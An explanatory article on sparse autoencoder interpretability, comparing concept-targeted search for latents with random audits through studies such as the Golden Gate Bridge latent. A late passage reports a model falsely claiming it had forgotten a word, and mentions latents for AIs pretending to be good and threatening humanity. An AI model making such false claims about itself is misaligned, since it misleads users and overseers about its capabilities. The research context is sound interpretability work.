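# Finding sparse autoencoder features: searching for a concept versus sampling at random

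## Sparse autoencoder latents and the ways to find them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. Each part is called a latent, and an SAE's latents make up its dictionary, which may hold anywhere from a few thousand to many millions. Ideally, a latent fires on one recognisable thing, such as text about a particular bridge, and stays at zero the rest of the time. Published reports show only a handful of latents from each dictionary, so a reader's impression of the whole dictionary depends heavily on how the researchers selected them.

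Many papers call a latent a "feature", but they often also use that word for the properties of text that the model itself represents, which an SAE can only estimate. Calling the SAE's own units "latents" avoids some confusion.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token, at each layer, as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Most neurons do not stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions a well-known neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons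 polysemantic, and an observer can infer very little about the input from seeing one activate.

The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions to hold them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. This causes interference, since one concept's presence looks like the faint presence of others, but the interference stays low as long as few concepts occur together. In their opening example, they trained a network to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped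 the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) give an example in which three colours share two dimensions, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). If the first coordinate is treated as a neuron, its value changes with every colour. Some different mixtures also land on the same point. For example, a dark red made of one third of a unit of red has the same coordinates as a salmon made of one unit of red and two thirds of a unit each of green and blue. Each point corresponds to only one mixture if mixtures can use at most two of the colours, and SAEs rely on the same restriction.

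Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the ambiguous neuron even though nothing is in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler cause. Even if concept directions are exactly perpendicular, rotating them away from the neuron axes makes each neuron mix several concepts. Under any of these explanations, it makes sense to look for directions instead of neurons.

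### What an SAE computes

The standard form of the calculation comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's report on SAEs for its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Let **x** be one activation vector of *D* numbers, and let the SAE have *F* latents, with *F* normally much larger than *D*. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how strongly each latent fires:

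$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i}$ is a list of *D* learned weights belonging to latent *i*, the dot multiplies it with **x** entry by entry and adds up the products, and $b^{enc}_i$ is a learned offset. ReLU turns every negative result into zero, which is what lets a latent be fully off. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector from the latents that are on:

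$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of latent *i*: the latent adds this vector to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, in proportion to how strongly it fires. The vector $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned constant that goes in every time. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss small:

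$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means an average over the training activations. The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second term is a penalty on the latents' activations, each multiplied by the length of its decoder direction and then summed. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the length factor, training could reduce the penalty while keeping the reconstruction the same, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match.

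The colour example can serve as a toy SAE, and it shows that an SAE can activate the correct latents at the wrong strengths. Use the three colour vectors as both encoder weights and decoder directions, and set all offsets to zero. For pure red, **x** = (1, 0), the dot products with the three vectors are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so only the red latent fires and the reconstruction is exact. Purple made of one unit of red and one of blue is (1/2, −√3/2), which gives 1/2, −1 and 1/2. The red and blue latents fire, but each at half the correct strength, and the squared error is 0.25.

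The training loss has no term for whether latents are meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat recovering the structure researchers hoped to find as separate from reconstruction and sparsity, with its own tests. The survey also covers designs that replace the ReLU and the activity penalty. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents active per input, BatchTopK applies that limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold that an activation must exceed. Latents in all these designs still have an activation and a decoder direction, so the terms below still apply.

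### What one can check about a latent

Researchers usually introduce a latent with its top-activating examples, the texts that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, print snippets from the top 20 examples for each latent they display. These examples often come with an automated label, a short description that a language model writes after reading texts that activate the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if the only evidence for it is a selection of activating examples. They ask that the label at least predict whether an unseen text will activate the latent.

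One reason for that caution is that, as Bricken and colleagues warn, many polysemantic neurons seem to represent a single concept when a reader sees only their strongest examples. The mixture of concepts becomes visible at lower activations. From here on, a latent is called monosemantic if it responds to one concept over its whole range of activation, including moderate and weak activations.

Two further measures compare a latent with a concept. Specificity is how often the concept is present when the latent fires, and sensitivity is how often the latent fires when the concept is present. Suppose a collection of 10,000 passages contains 200 about beekeeping, and a latent fires on 50 passages, 48 of them about beekeeping. Its specificity is 48 out of 50, or 96%, and its sensitivity is 48 out of 200, or 24%. A looser version of the latent that fires on 950 passages, 190 of them about beekeeping,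 has a sensitivity of 95% but a specificity of only 20%. If beekeeping passages still cause its twenty strongest activations, a page of top examples will look as convincing as before.

Low sensitivity is harder to notice than low specificity because it shows up in texts where the latent fails to activate, and displays of activating examples leave those texts out. Templeton and colleagues scored specificity for several latents but had more difficulty with sensitivity, in part because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, worked around this by giving a language model a latent's activating examples without a label, having it write similar texts, and counting how many of the new texts activated the latent. This measures sensitivity to text like the examples, which may be narrower than any concept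 one would name.

The study tested an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The study excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples from two million tokens. Average sensitivity, the share of new texts on which a latent fires, was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents, but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. A latent for mathematics may stay off when the text is about algebra, because a narrower algebra latent fires in its place and the sparsity penalty favors using one latent over two.

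### More latents than anyone can read

All these checks take effort, and there are too many latents to check one by one. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, and as live otherwise.

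| Sonnet dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In each of the three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One person spending a minute on each live latent in the largest dictionary would need 200,000 hours, or about a century of full-time work.

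Whether a latent counts as dead always depends on the sample. A latent for something that appears once in a hundred million tokens would most likely count as dead in the Sonnet test, but it might fire in a longer sample. Bricken and colleagues could use a sample of 100 million examples because their main dictionary had only 4,096 latents. They found 168 latents that never fired and another 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million and had other odd properties. They excluded both groups before judging the rest.

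Nobody can examine every latent, so researchers need a rule for choosing which ones to examine. Most rules in use are forms of concept-targeted search, which starts from a chosen concept and returns latents that seem to match it.

The most direct way to find a latent for a concept is to feed the model a prompt about it and rank latents by how strongly they fire. Templeton and colleagues call targeted prompts their primary strategy. After finding one interesting latent, a user can look at its decoder neighbours, the latents whose decoder directions make the smallest angle with its own, which often concern related subjects. If the whole dictionary has automated labels, a user can also search them by keyword. Contrastive selection takes two sets of texts, one with some property and one without, and ranks latents by how differently they fire on the two. Templeton and colleagues did this on a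 small scale with secure and vulnerable code, fitting a simple classifier to latent activity to identify the latents that distinguished them. They also ranked latents by their estimated effect on the model's next word, which can surface latents that rank low by activation.

A uniform random audit starts with the latents instead of a concept. The researcher fixes a set of latents, draws from it with equal probability, and rates every latent drawn, including those that make no sense to anyone. Bricken and colleagues built a modest version into their public viewer, where readers can view a dictionary's latents in random order and judge them for themselves.

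Searching for a concept and sampling at random suit different questions. A search can show whether a clean latent exists for a given concept, meaning one that is monosemantic and has a description that holds up on new text. One good example is enough to show this, and searching is a fair way to find it, provided the latent is tested afterward on fresh text. Templeton and colleagues state this aim when they present their first four latents: "Our goal is just to demonstrate that interpretable features exist".

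The other question is what share of latents is clean. After presenting a set of latents that they call cherry-picked, Bricken and colleagues ask, "how interpretable are the rest of the features?" Answering that requires a random sample, because chosen examples can't show how common clean latents are. It also requires deciding which latents to sample from. If every live latent in the largest Sonnet dictionary were clean, the clean share would be 100% of the live latents but only 35% of the dictionary.

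## Four hand-picked latents and a blind audit (2023)

Bricken and colleagues presented a showcase of hand-picked latents and a random audit in the same paper. Both came from the same SAE, so they are fairly easy to compare. The language model was a very small transformer (the standard design for language models) with one layer, whose 512 neurons supplied the activation vectors. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and then trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion of its activation vectors. Most of their analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents, eight for each neuron. They also trained a second language model that differed only in its random starting point, to see whether the same latents would appear again.

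### The showcase

The four showcased latents respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a scheme for writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits. Several latents may fire in each of these contexts, and Bricken and colleagues mainly studied the most active one. This is concept-targeted search, since they started from the context and then picked the latent. They say they "cherry-picked" the four "to be easier to analyze", meaning that a short program can recognise each context from its characters alone, which would be hard for a context such as text about fantasy games. This choice made precise measurement possible, but it probably also favoured clean latents, because a clearly defined context should be easier for a latent to follow than one that depends on meaning.

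For each context they built a computational proxy, a score for how much more probable a string *s* is in that context than in the training text as a whole:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

They estimated $P(s)$ by multiplying the overall frequencies of the tokens in the string. For DNA, they calculated $P(s \mid \text{context})$ by treating the string as a random sequence of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. Suppose a string consists of two three-letter tokens, each of which makes up one in 100,000 tokens of the training text. Then $P(s \mid \text{DNA})$ is (1/4)⁶, about 0.00024, and $P(s)$ is 10⁻¹⁰, so the score, which is the natural logarithm of their ratio, is about 14.7. A positive score means that the string is more typical of DNA than of text in general. The base64 proxy works the same way with 64 permitted characters, and any other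 character gets a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which sharply lowers the score.

Arabic and Hebrew characters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, so a program can identify them directly. Bayes' rule turns the ratio into $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s) / P(\text{Arabic})$, and the numerator is 1 for a string made entirely of Arabic characters. If Arabic makes up 0.13% of the text, such a string scores ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6. A latent can respond to earlier tokens as well as the current one, so each token's score is the highest among the strings ending at that token.

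By this measure, Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent fires. That share rises with activation, from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Even 25% is almost 200 times the base rate, and some of the other 75% may be punctuation inside Arabic text, which the proxy doesn't count as Arabic. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most, because in a one-layer model a latent's effect on the output is nearly proportional to its activation. That is a good reason to care less about the weak activations, but it doesn't make the latent monosemantic over its whole range.

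The showcased Arabic latent also misses some Arabic. In a random set of examples, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent fired on exactly those instances. Many Arabic characters take up two tokens, and the showcased latent typically fires only on the second, while a third latent fires on the first.

The researchers correlated each latent's activity with its proxy to combine specificity and sensitivity in one number. For each showcased latent, they also searched the second model's dictionary for the latent with the most similar activity.

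| Showcased latent | Correlation with its proxy | Correlation with its closest match in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

A low correlation between a latent and its proxy can come from errors in either one. Bricken and colleagues looked at examples where the DNA latent and its proxy disagreed. In all but two, the latent had fired on real DNA that the proxy missed, for instance because of a space between triplets. For Hebrew, they suggest that some of the gap arises because a companion latent fires on the first token of a split character. They attribute the base64 gap mostly to the proxy, which also responds to hexadecimal strings (digits and the letters A to F) because these contain only characters that base64 permits. The SAE has a separate latent for hexadecimal, as well as two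 more base64 latents, one that prefers digits and one for base64 that encodes plain text. The DNA explanation has the best support because it comes from checking individual disagreements. The base64 explanation is plausible, but the paper offers it only as a belief.

The researchers also tested how the latents affect the model's output. When they held the Arabic latent at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the model produced Arabic text. Examining neurons would not have led them to this latent, because only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those 20 was Arabic.

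The median latent in the dictionary had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron. The correlations for the four showcased latents, in the last column of the table, are all well above 0.72, so on this measure the four are better than typical.

### The audit

For the remaining latents, Bricken and colleagues trusted no metric more than human judgment. Their annotator was Adam Jermyn, a co-author who had helped write the scoring rubric. They describe him as blinded, which presumably means he did not know whether he was rating a latent or a neuron. He may sometimes have been able to guess, because the two can look quite different to someone who knows both. In the random examples used for the paper's automated tests, latents had zero activation 88% of the time on average, compared with 54% for neurons.

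The annotator first formed an interpretation from examples at all activation levels and from the output tokens that the latent or neuron made more likely. He then gave points for:

- confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3);
- how well the highlighted, strongly activating tokens fit it (0 to 5);
- how well the promoted output tokens fit it (0 to 3);
- if some output tokens did not fit, whether their effects were clearly separate in size from those that did (0 or 1);
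- how specific the interpretation was (0 to 3).

The maximum score is 14, because full marks for the output tokens make the one-point item irrelevant. The researchers considered scores above 8 "quite interpretable", a cut-off they call very subjective. A latent could exceed that cut-off even if none of its promoted tokens made sense, since full marks elsewhere would give it 11.

The researchers thought their earlier work had relied too much on the strongest activations, where a polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic. This time they divided the range between zero and the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. The annotator scored each sampled interval separately, judging whether it fit the interpretation of the latent as a whole. He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, an average of about 2.5 each.

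When most activations are weak, sampling evenly across activation strengths still gives them less weight than they have in ordinary text. If 90% of a latent's activations fall in the lowest interval, that interval supplies only one sample in eleven. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tested automated labels on activating examples drawn from deciles, each containing a tenth of the activations, plus random examples on which the latent does not fire. In the same example, nine of the ten deciles would lie in the lowest interval. A latent with messy weak activations would therefore tend to look worse under EleutherAI's scheme than in the 2023 audit.

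The median latent interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The annotator's leniency might move a score by a few points, but it seems unlikely to produce a gap this wide.

Strong activations fit the interpretations better than weak ones, as with the Arabic latent. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent may point at a slight angle to its ideal direction. If the angle is 20 degrees, the latent responds to its intended concept at 94% of full strength (the cosine of 20 degrees), but it can also respond to an unrelated concept at up to 34% (the sine). Its strongest activations would come from the intended concept, while weaker ones would come from a mix of intended and unrelated concepts.

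The language model itself may also cause some of the mess. *Limitations on the interpretability of learned features*, an Alignment Forum post that uses an SAE from the 2023 paper as a case study, points out that a model needs enough capacity before a layer to compute an ideally interpretable concept and enough after it to act on that concept. A one-layer model has little of either, so even a perfect SAE might find latents in it that are hard to describe.

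### Automated scores

Human rating was slow, so the researchers also used Anthropic's language model Claude to rate latents on a larger scale. For each latent, Claude read 49 examples from the whole activation range, including some on which the latent might not fire, and wrote a label. In a separate session, it used only that label to predict the latent's activation on every token of 60 new nine-token examples, or 540 tokens in total. The researchers compared these predictions with the true activations by rank correlation. Claude predicted the activations of latents significantly better than those of neurons.

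In another test, Claude judged from the label whether a token was likely to come next after the latent fired. Half the tokens were ones that the latent promoted and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents, about halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and 58% of the time for neurons.

The researchers note in an appendix that half of the 60 examples in the activation test came from texts chosen because the latent fires on them. In ordinary text, most latents fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. When the researchers reweighted the examples to match ordinary text, many latents' scores dropped close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. They prefer the unweighted scores, arguing that reweighted scores give labels credit for predicting that a latent won't fire and fall sharply with even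 a few false alarms.

That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to compare latents with neurons, but false alarms matter a lot to someone who wants to use a label on real text. If a latent fires on 100 tokens in a million, and its label correctly predicts all 100 but also wrongly predicts activity on 1% of the rest, the label would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and only 1% of its positive predictions would be right. The same label could do well on a test in which half the examples were chosen to contain activations.

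### From the sample to the dictionary

The audit covered only 3,636 of the dictionary's latents, or 89%, because Bricken and colleagues had excluded the dead ones and the rarely firing ones, which they call "ultralow density". If 90% of the 3,636 were clean and none of the excluded ones were, 80% of the whole dictionary would be clean. They excluded the ultralow-density latents because they think these are an artefact of SAE training and because, on informal inspection, they found almost none interpretable. But these latents do occasionally fire, and anyone browsing the full dictionary will come across them.

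This kind of exclusion can matter much more in other dictionaries. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication appears alongside the paper, trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of its latents were interpretable. None were dead, but more than half belonged to a cluster of latents that each fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, so excluding the cluster would have removed most of the dictionary. Almost all the latents in the cluster had nearly the same encoder weights, and he could not work out what their shared direction represented.

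The small sample also limits the conclusions. The paper's summary mentions human analysis of "a large random sample", but the section describing the work calls the number of scored samples small. The 162 rated units included neurons, so the annotator saw fewer than 5% of the 3,636 eligible latents. If half of the 162 were latents, and 80% of those were clean, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. That is enough to show that a typical latent is far easier to interpret than a typical neuron in this layer, but the sample is too small to reveal much about unusual kinds of latent.

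Interval scores are also hard to convert into a share of clean latents, because a monosemantic latent has to be consistent in all of its intervals. For example, if every latent has 11 intervals and 10% of all intervals fail, then 90% of latents are clean if the failures are concentrated in a tenth of them, but only 31% (0.9¹¹) are clean if failures are independent. With only two or three scored intervals per latent, the audit can't easily distinguish these cases.

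A uniform sample counts a rare, weak latent as much as one that fires often and strongly. When discussing their caveats, the researchers mention the importance of latents and suggest sorting the public viewer by maximum activation or density to check whether importance changes the results. They believe the caveats don't affect their results because they have looked through many latents in the viewer. That browsing wasn't blind, so it is weaker evidence than the audit. The share of latents that are interpretable also differs from the share of the layer's function that those latents explain. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, but the researchers warn against relying on that number alone, partly because some of the latents responsible for it may not be cleanly interpretable.

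*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that rating latents by how well their activating texts can be explained assumes that each latent has a single meaning. If that assumption is false, a latent could score badly while still playing a regular part in the model's computation. High scores can also mislead, which is why Bricken and colleagues ran a control on a model with shuffled weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later examined this concern in larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

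At least one reader expected more than the audit supports. Tom Angsten, who set out to replicate the paper, writes that he began with "high expectations" for how interpretable the latents would be. When he found one he could not interpret, his explanations included poor SAE settings and a bug in his own code. Those are worth checking, but a correct replication should also produce some uninterpretable latents. A median of 12 gives little information about the lowest scores, and Bricken and colleagues caution that not all of their latents are necessarily "cleanly interpretable".

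## The Golden Gate Bridge latent: ranking activations on a prompt

The best-known latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues use it to illustrate targeted prompts, their main way of finding latents.

### From a prompt to a label

The search takes four steps:

1. Write a text that mentions the concept and run it through the model as far as the SAE's layer.
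2. Choose one token and put its activation vector through the SAE's encoder.
3. Sort the latents that fire, strongest first.
4. Read the automated labels from the top of the list, then check the activating examples of any latent that looks promising.

The choice of token matters because a language model processes text from left to right. Its activations at "Golden" can't depend on the words that follow, but its activations at "Bridge" can reflect the whole name. Few latents fire on any one token, so sorting them is quick. The labels save the most time, because without them the searcher would have to read examples for every candidate.

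For the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest latents respond to:

1. the Golden Gate Bridge;
2. the word "bridge" in several languages, including Russian;
3. words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate";
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, such as the German Königin-Luise-Brücke;
5. the names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

The ranking reduces millions of latents to five, and a person then chooses one to display. Here the choice was easy because the strongest latent also best matched the concept. The other four fired on the same token because it also fit what they track, but none of them is specific to this bridge. Two track words or phrases, one tracks a type of name, and one tracks landmarks in general.

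These four latents may be clean, since each has a clear description. The second selection therefore favours latents that match the searcher's concept rather than latents that are clean. It also hides how the dictionary divides the token among several latents. A reader who sees only the first latent might think that the model's activity at "Bridge" is a single Golden Gate Bridge unit, when at least five related latents are firing.

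If the dictionary had no latent for this particular bridge, the same search would have returned a latent for phrases containing "Golden Gate" and another for the names of bridges. A searcher could have presented either with a slightly different label. A search like this will rarely fail to find a match unless the searcher decides in advance what counts as one.

### Prompt sets and negative prompts

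A single prompt often works less well than this one did, because the strongest latents frequently respond to punctuation, syntax or particular words unrelated to the concept. Templeton and colleagues therefore used several prompts on the same subject and kept only the latents that fired on all of them. They often added negative prompts, which were similar but lacked the concept, and removed any latent that fired on those. Sometimes they had a Claude model write the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good.

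Negative prompts were especially useful with images. The SAEs were trained only on text, but many latents also fire on pictures, and some fire strongly on almost any picture. The researchers therefore removed every latent that fired on a photograph of Taylor Swift. The strongest remaining latent for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was also the strongest for the text. The next two respond to places and telephone numbers in San Francisco, and the fourth to descriptions of landmarks and nature trails.

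A single negative prompt removes only the latents that fire on it. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and filtered out latents that also fired on a question about the weather. The 12 latents they list include one for ghosts and souls, one for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and one for insincere replies such as "I'm fine". Others are for quotation marks, negation and first-person pronouns. These could easily fire on a conversation about feelings without revealing anything about how the model represents itself. The researchers urge caution in interpreting the whole list.

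For insecure code, Scaling Monosemanticity went beyond a handful of prompts and fitted a linear classifier to a small set of secure and vulnerable programs. The classifier predicts whether a program is vulnerable from a weighted sum of the latents' activations, so latents with large weights help to separate the two groups. One latent found this way, in the 1M dictionary, fires on security vulnerabilities and also on images of people getting past security measures. When it was held at five times its highest observed activation, the model wrote a program that reserved one byte too few for a string and never released the memory. A classifier can pick up any difference between the groups, including an accidental one such as formatting, so the tests on images and on the model's output add support for the link to security vulnerabilities.

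Searching an SAE with a few prompts has an advantage over building a new direction from the same prompts. In several case studies, Templeton and colleagues built directions by subtracting the model's average activity on the negative prompts from its average activity on the positive ones. They couldn't interpret any of these directions by looking at the examples that activated them, and most failed to change the model's behaviour as expected. With only a few examples, the difference between the two averages includes many accidental differences between the texts. A search of the SAE is limited to directions it has already learned from a large amount of text. This is a fair argument for using an SAE to look for a concept, though the researchers note that the older methods may do better with more data.

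A prompt can also lead to a concept the searcher hadn't thought of. When the researchers asked the model to forget a word, it said it had, although its design makes this impossible. They looked at the latents active just before this reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Holding that latent at twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. However, a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer, so the experiment doesn't establish that internal conflict in particular caused the false claim.

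### When the wording changes

Searching with one prompt assumes that a latent for the concept will fire on any reasonable wording. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested a simple version of this assumption by asking whether "This is a yellow shovel" activates the same latents as "This is a shovel", plus some for yellow.

They built 200 sequences that each began with a bare noun and added up to five adjectives. At every step they recorded which latents fired on the noun itself, and they calculated the share of the original latents that had gone silent:

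$$\text{lost share} = \frac{\text{latents active on the bare noun but not after the adjectives}}{\text{latents active on the bare noun}}$$

Adding adjectives to a noun such as "shovel" typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents that fired on the noun alone. This share tended to rise in deeper layers, and the first adjective usually caused the largest change. The pattern appeared in language models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and with several kinds of SAE. Claude 3 Sonnet was not among the models.

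Some of this loss occurs in TopK SAEs because they keep a fixed number of latents active, so any new latent must push out an old one. But other designs showed similar losses. Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption, in which a narrower latent replaces a broader one, explains most of the effect, because SAEs designed to reduce it behaved much like the rest. Interference between decoder directions may contribute, but in simulations it didn't reproduce the way losses grew with depth.

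Their measure counts the loss of a barely active latent as much as the loss of the strongest, so it can't show how often a latent in the top five would disappear. Strong latents may well be more stable. Even so, a searcher who finds no shovel latent with "yellow shovel" should try other wordings before concluding that the dictionary has none.

The result also suggests a problem with keeping only latents that fire on every prompt in a set. Suppose a searcher starts with one prompt and adds four rewordings, each of which independently stops 30% of the original latents from firing. Only 24% of the original latents (0.7⁴) would fire on all five prompts. Real losses probably overlap, so more would survive, but the filter could still discard a latent that tracks the concept well but doesn't fire on one of the wordings. Ranking latents by the number of prompts they fire on would avoid this.

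### How much of its activity concerns the bridge?

A high rank on one prompt is little evidence of what a latent does elsewhere, so Templeton and colleagues ran several more tests on the bridge latent. To test specificity, they took roughly 1,000 of its activations and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rate how well each text fit the proposed description. A score of 0 meant the description was irrelevant to the text, and 3 meant it cleanly identified the text that caused the activation. Nearly all strong activations were on text about the bridge. Weaker activations fit the description less well, and some were on text about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

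They made one basic check of sensitivity. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent on every sentence they show. This is good evidence that it responds to more than the English name. But the opening sentence of an encyclopaedia article is about as clear a description of the bridge as there is, so the check doesn't measure how often the latent misses a passing mention.

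*Scaling Monosemanticity* also tested how the Golden Gate Bridge latent affects the model by clamping it. Clamping replaces the latent's activation with a fixed value at every token and leaves the rest of the reconstruction and the SAE's error unchanged. With the latent clamped to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Since the latent would normally be off in that conversation, this shows that its decoder direction affects the model in a way that fits the label. It shows much less about the latent's ordinary activity, which is far weaker.

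*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post written soon after the report, argues that naming the latent after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". According to the post, the median activation scored 0, so the latent fires mostly on text unrelated to the bridge. The post says the label fits only very strong activations, which make up less than 10% of the total. Both figures are rough estimates read by eye from the report's chart. The post also criticises the report for sampling examples from equal intervals of activation, as the 2023 audit did, instead of from deciles.

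People who replied to the post agreed that a latent shouldn't be defined by its strongest examples, but argued, as Bricken and colleagues had for the Arabic latent, that strong activations matter more than weak ones. One commenter, who had worked on SAEs with the post's author, said that removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less, and suggested weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose a latent fires 900 times at strength 1 on unrelated text and 100 times at strength 20 on text about the bridge. Only 10% of its activations are on text about the bridge, but they make up 2,000 of the 2,900 total activation, or 69%.

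Templeton and colleagues report that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without much loss in reconstruction. Someone who wanted to use the latent as a detector could therefore set a threshold. But according to the forum post, a high threshold would miss some real cases. The best threshold depends on how much each kind of error matters, and the specificity ratings help assess only false alarms.

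A latent for errors in code received more varied tests than the bridge latent. The researchers first noticed it because it fired on a misspelled variable name in Python. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on other mistakes, such as division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. When they clamped it to three times its maximum, the model predicted an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug.

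The same commenter worried that weak activations of other latents might also represent code errors, but took this last result as evidence against that, describing it as the effect of removing the latent. Removing the latent would have meant setting it to zero. The researchers instead set it to minus five times its maximum, which pushes the model strongly in the opposite direction and could also cancel the contributions of other latents. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the label on strong activations than for what weak activations do.

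These tests show that a dictionary for a large model can contain a latent whose strong activations are reliably about one bridge, in several languages and in images, and whose effect on the model is consistent with that meaning. They don't establish that the bridge latent is monosemantic over its whole activation range.

### How many concepts have a latent?

Templeton and colleagues also used prompt searches to estimate how much of a subject a dictionary covers. They gave the model a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the final token. Claude 3 Sonnet labeled each one, and a person judged whether any of the five labels identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responded to. A label about mid-20th-century physicists would fail, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

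Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents in the 34M dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. They concluded that the model represents many things that don't have their own latent in the dictionary. The dictionary can still reconstruct some of that information by combining latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

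Taking the best of five labels makes success more likely, because only one has to match. This helps borderline labels most. A latent for a wider part of London might get a label that adds "especially Hackney" because of a few examples, and each borough has five chances to receive such a label. If each label had an independent 10% chance of passing by mistake, at least one of the five would pass 41% of the time.

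We also can't work out from this figure what share of the latents is clean. The search produced up to five candidate labels for each of London's 32 boroughs, or 160 in total, and about 19 boroughs passed. The number of matching labels could be anywhere from 19 (12%), with one per successful borough, to 95 (about 60%), with all five. The test doesn't check whether the matching latents respond to anything else.

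The method could also make 60% too low, because a borough's latent might rank sixth, fire on an earlier token, or have a poor label. The figure is best read as the success rate of one particular search, and the true share of boroughs with a latent may be higher or lower.

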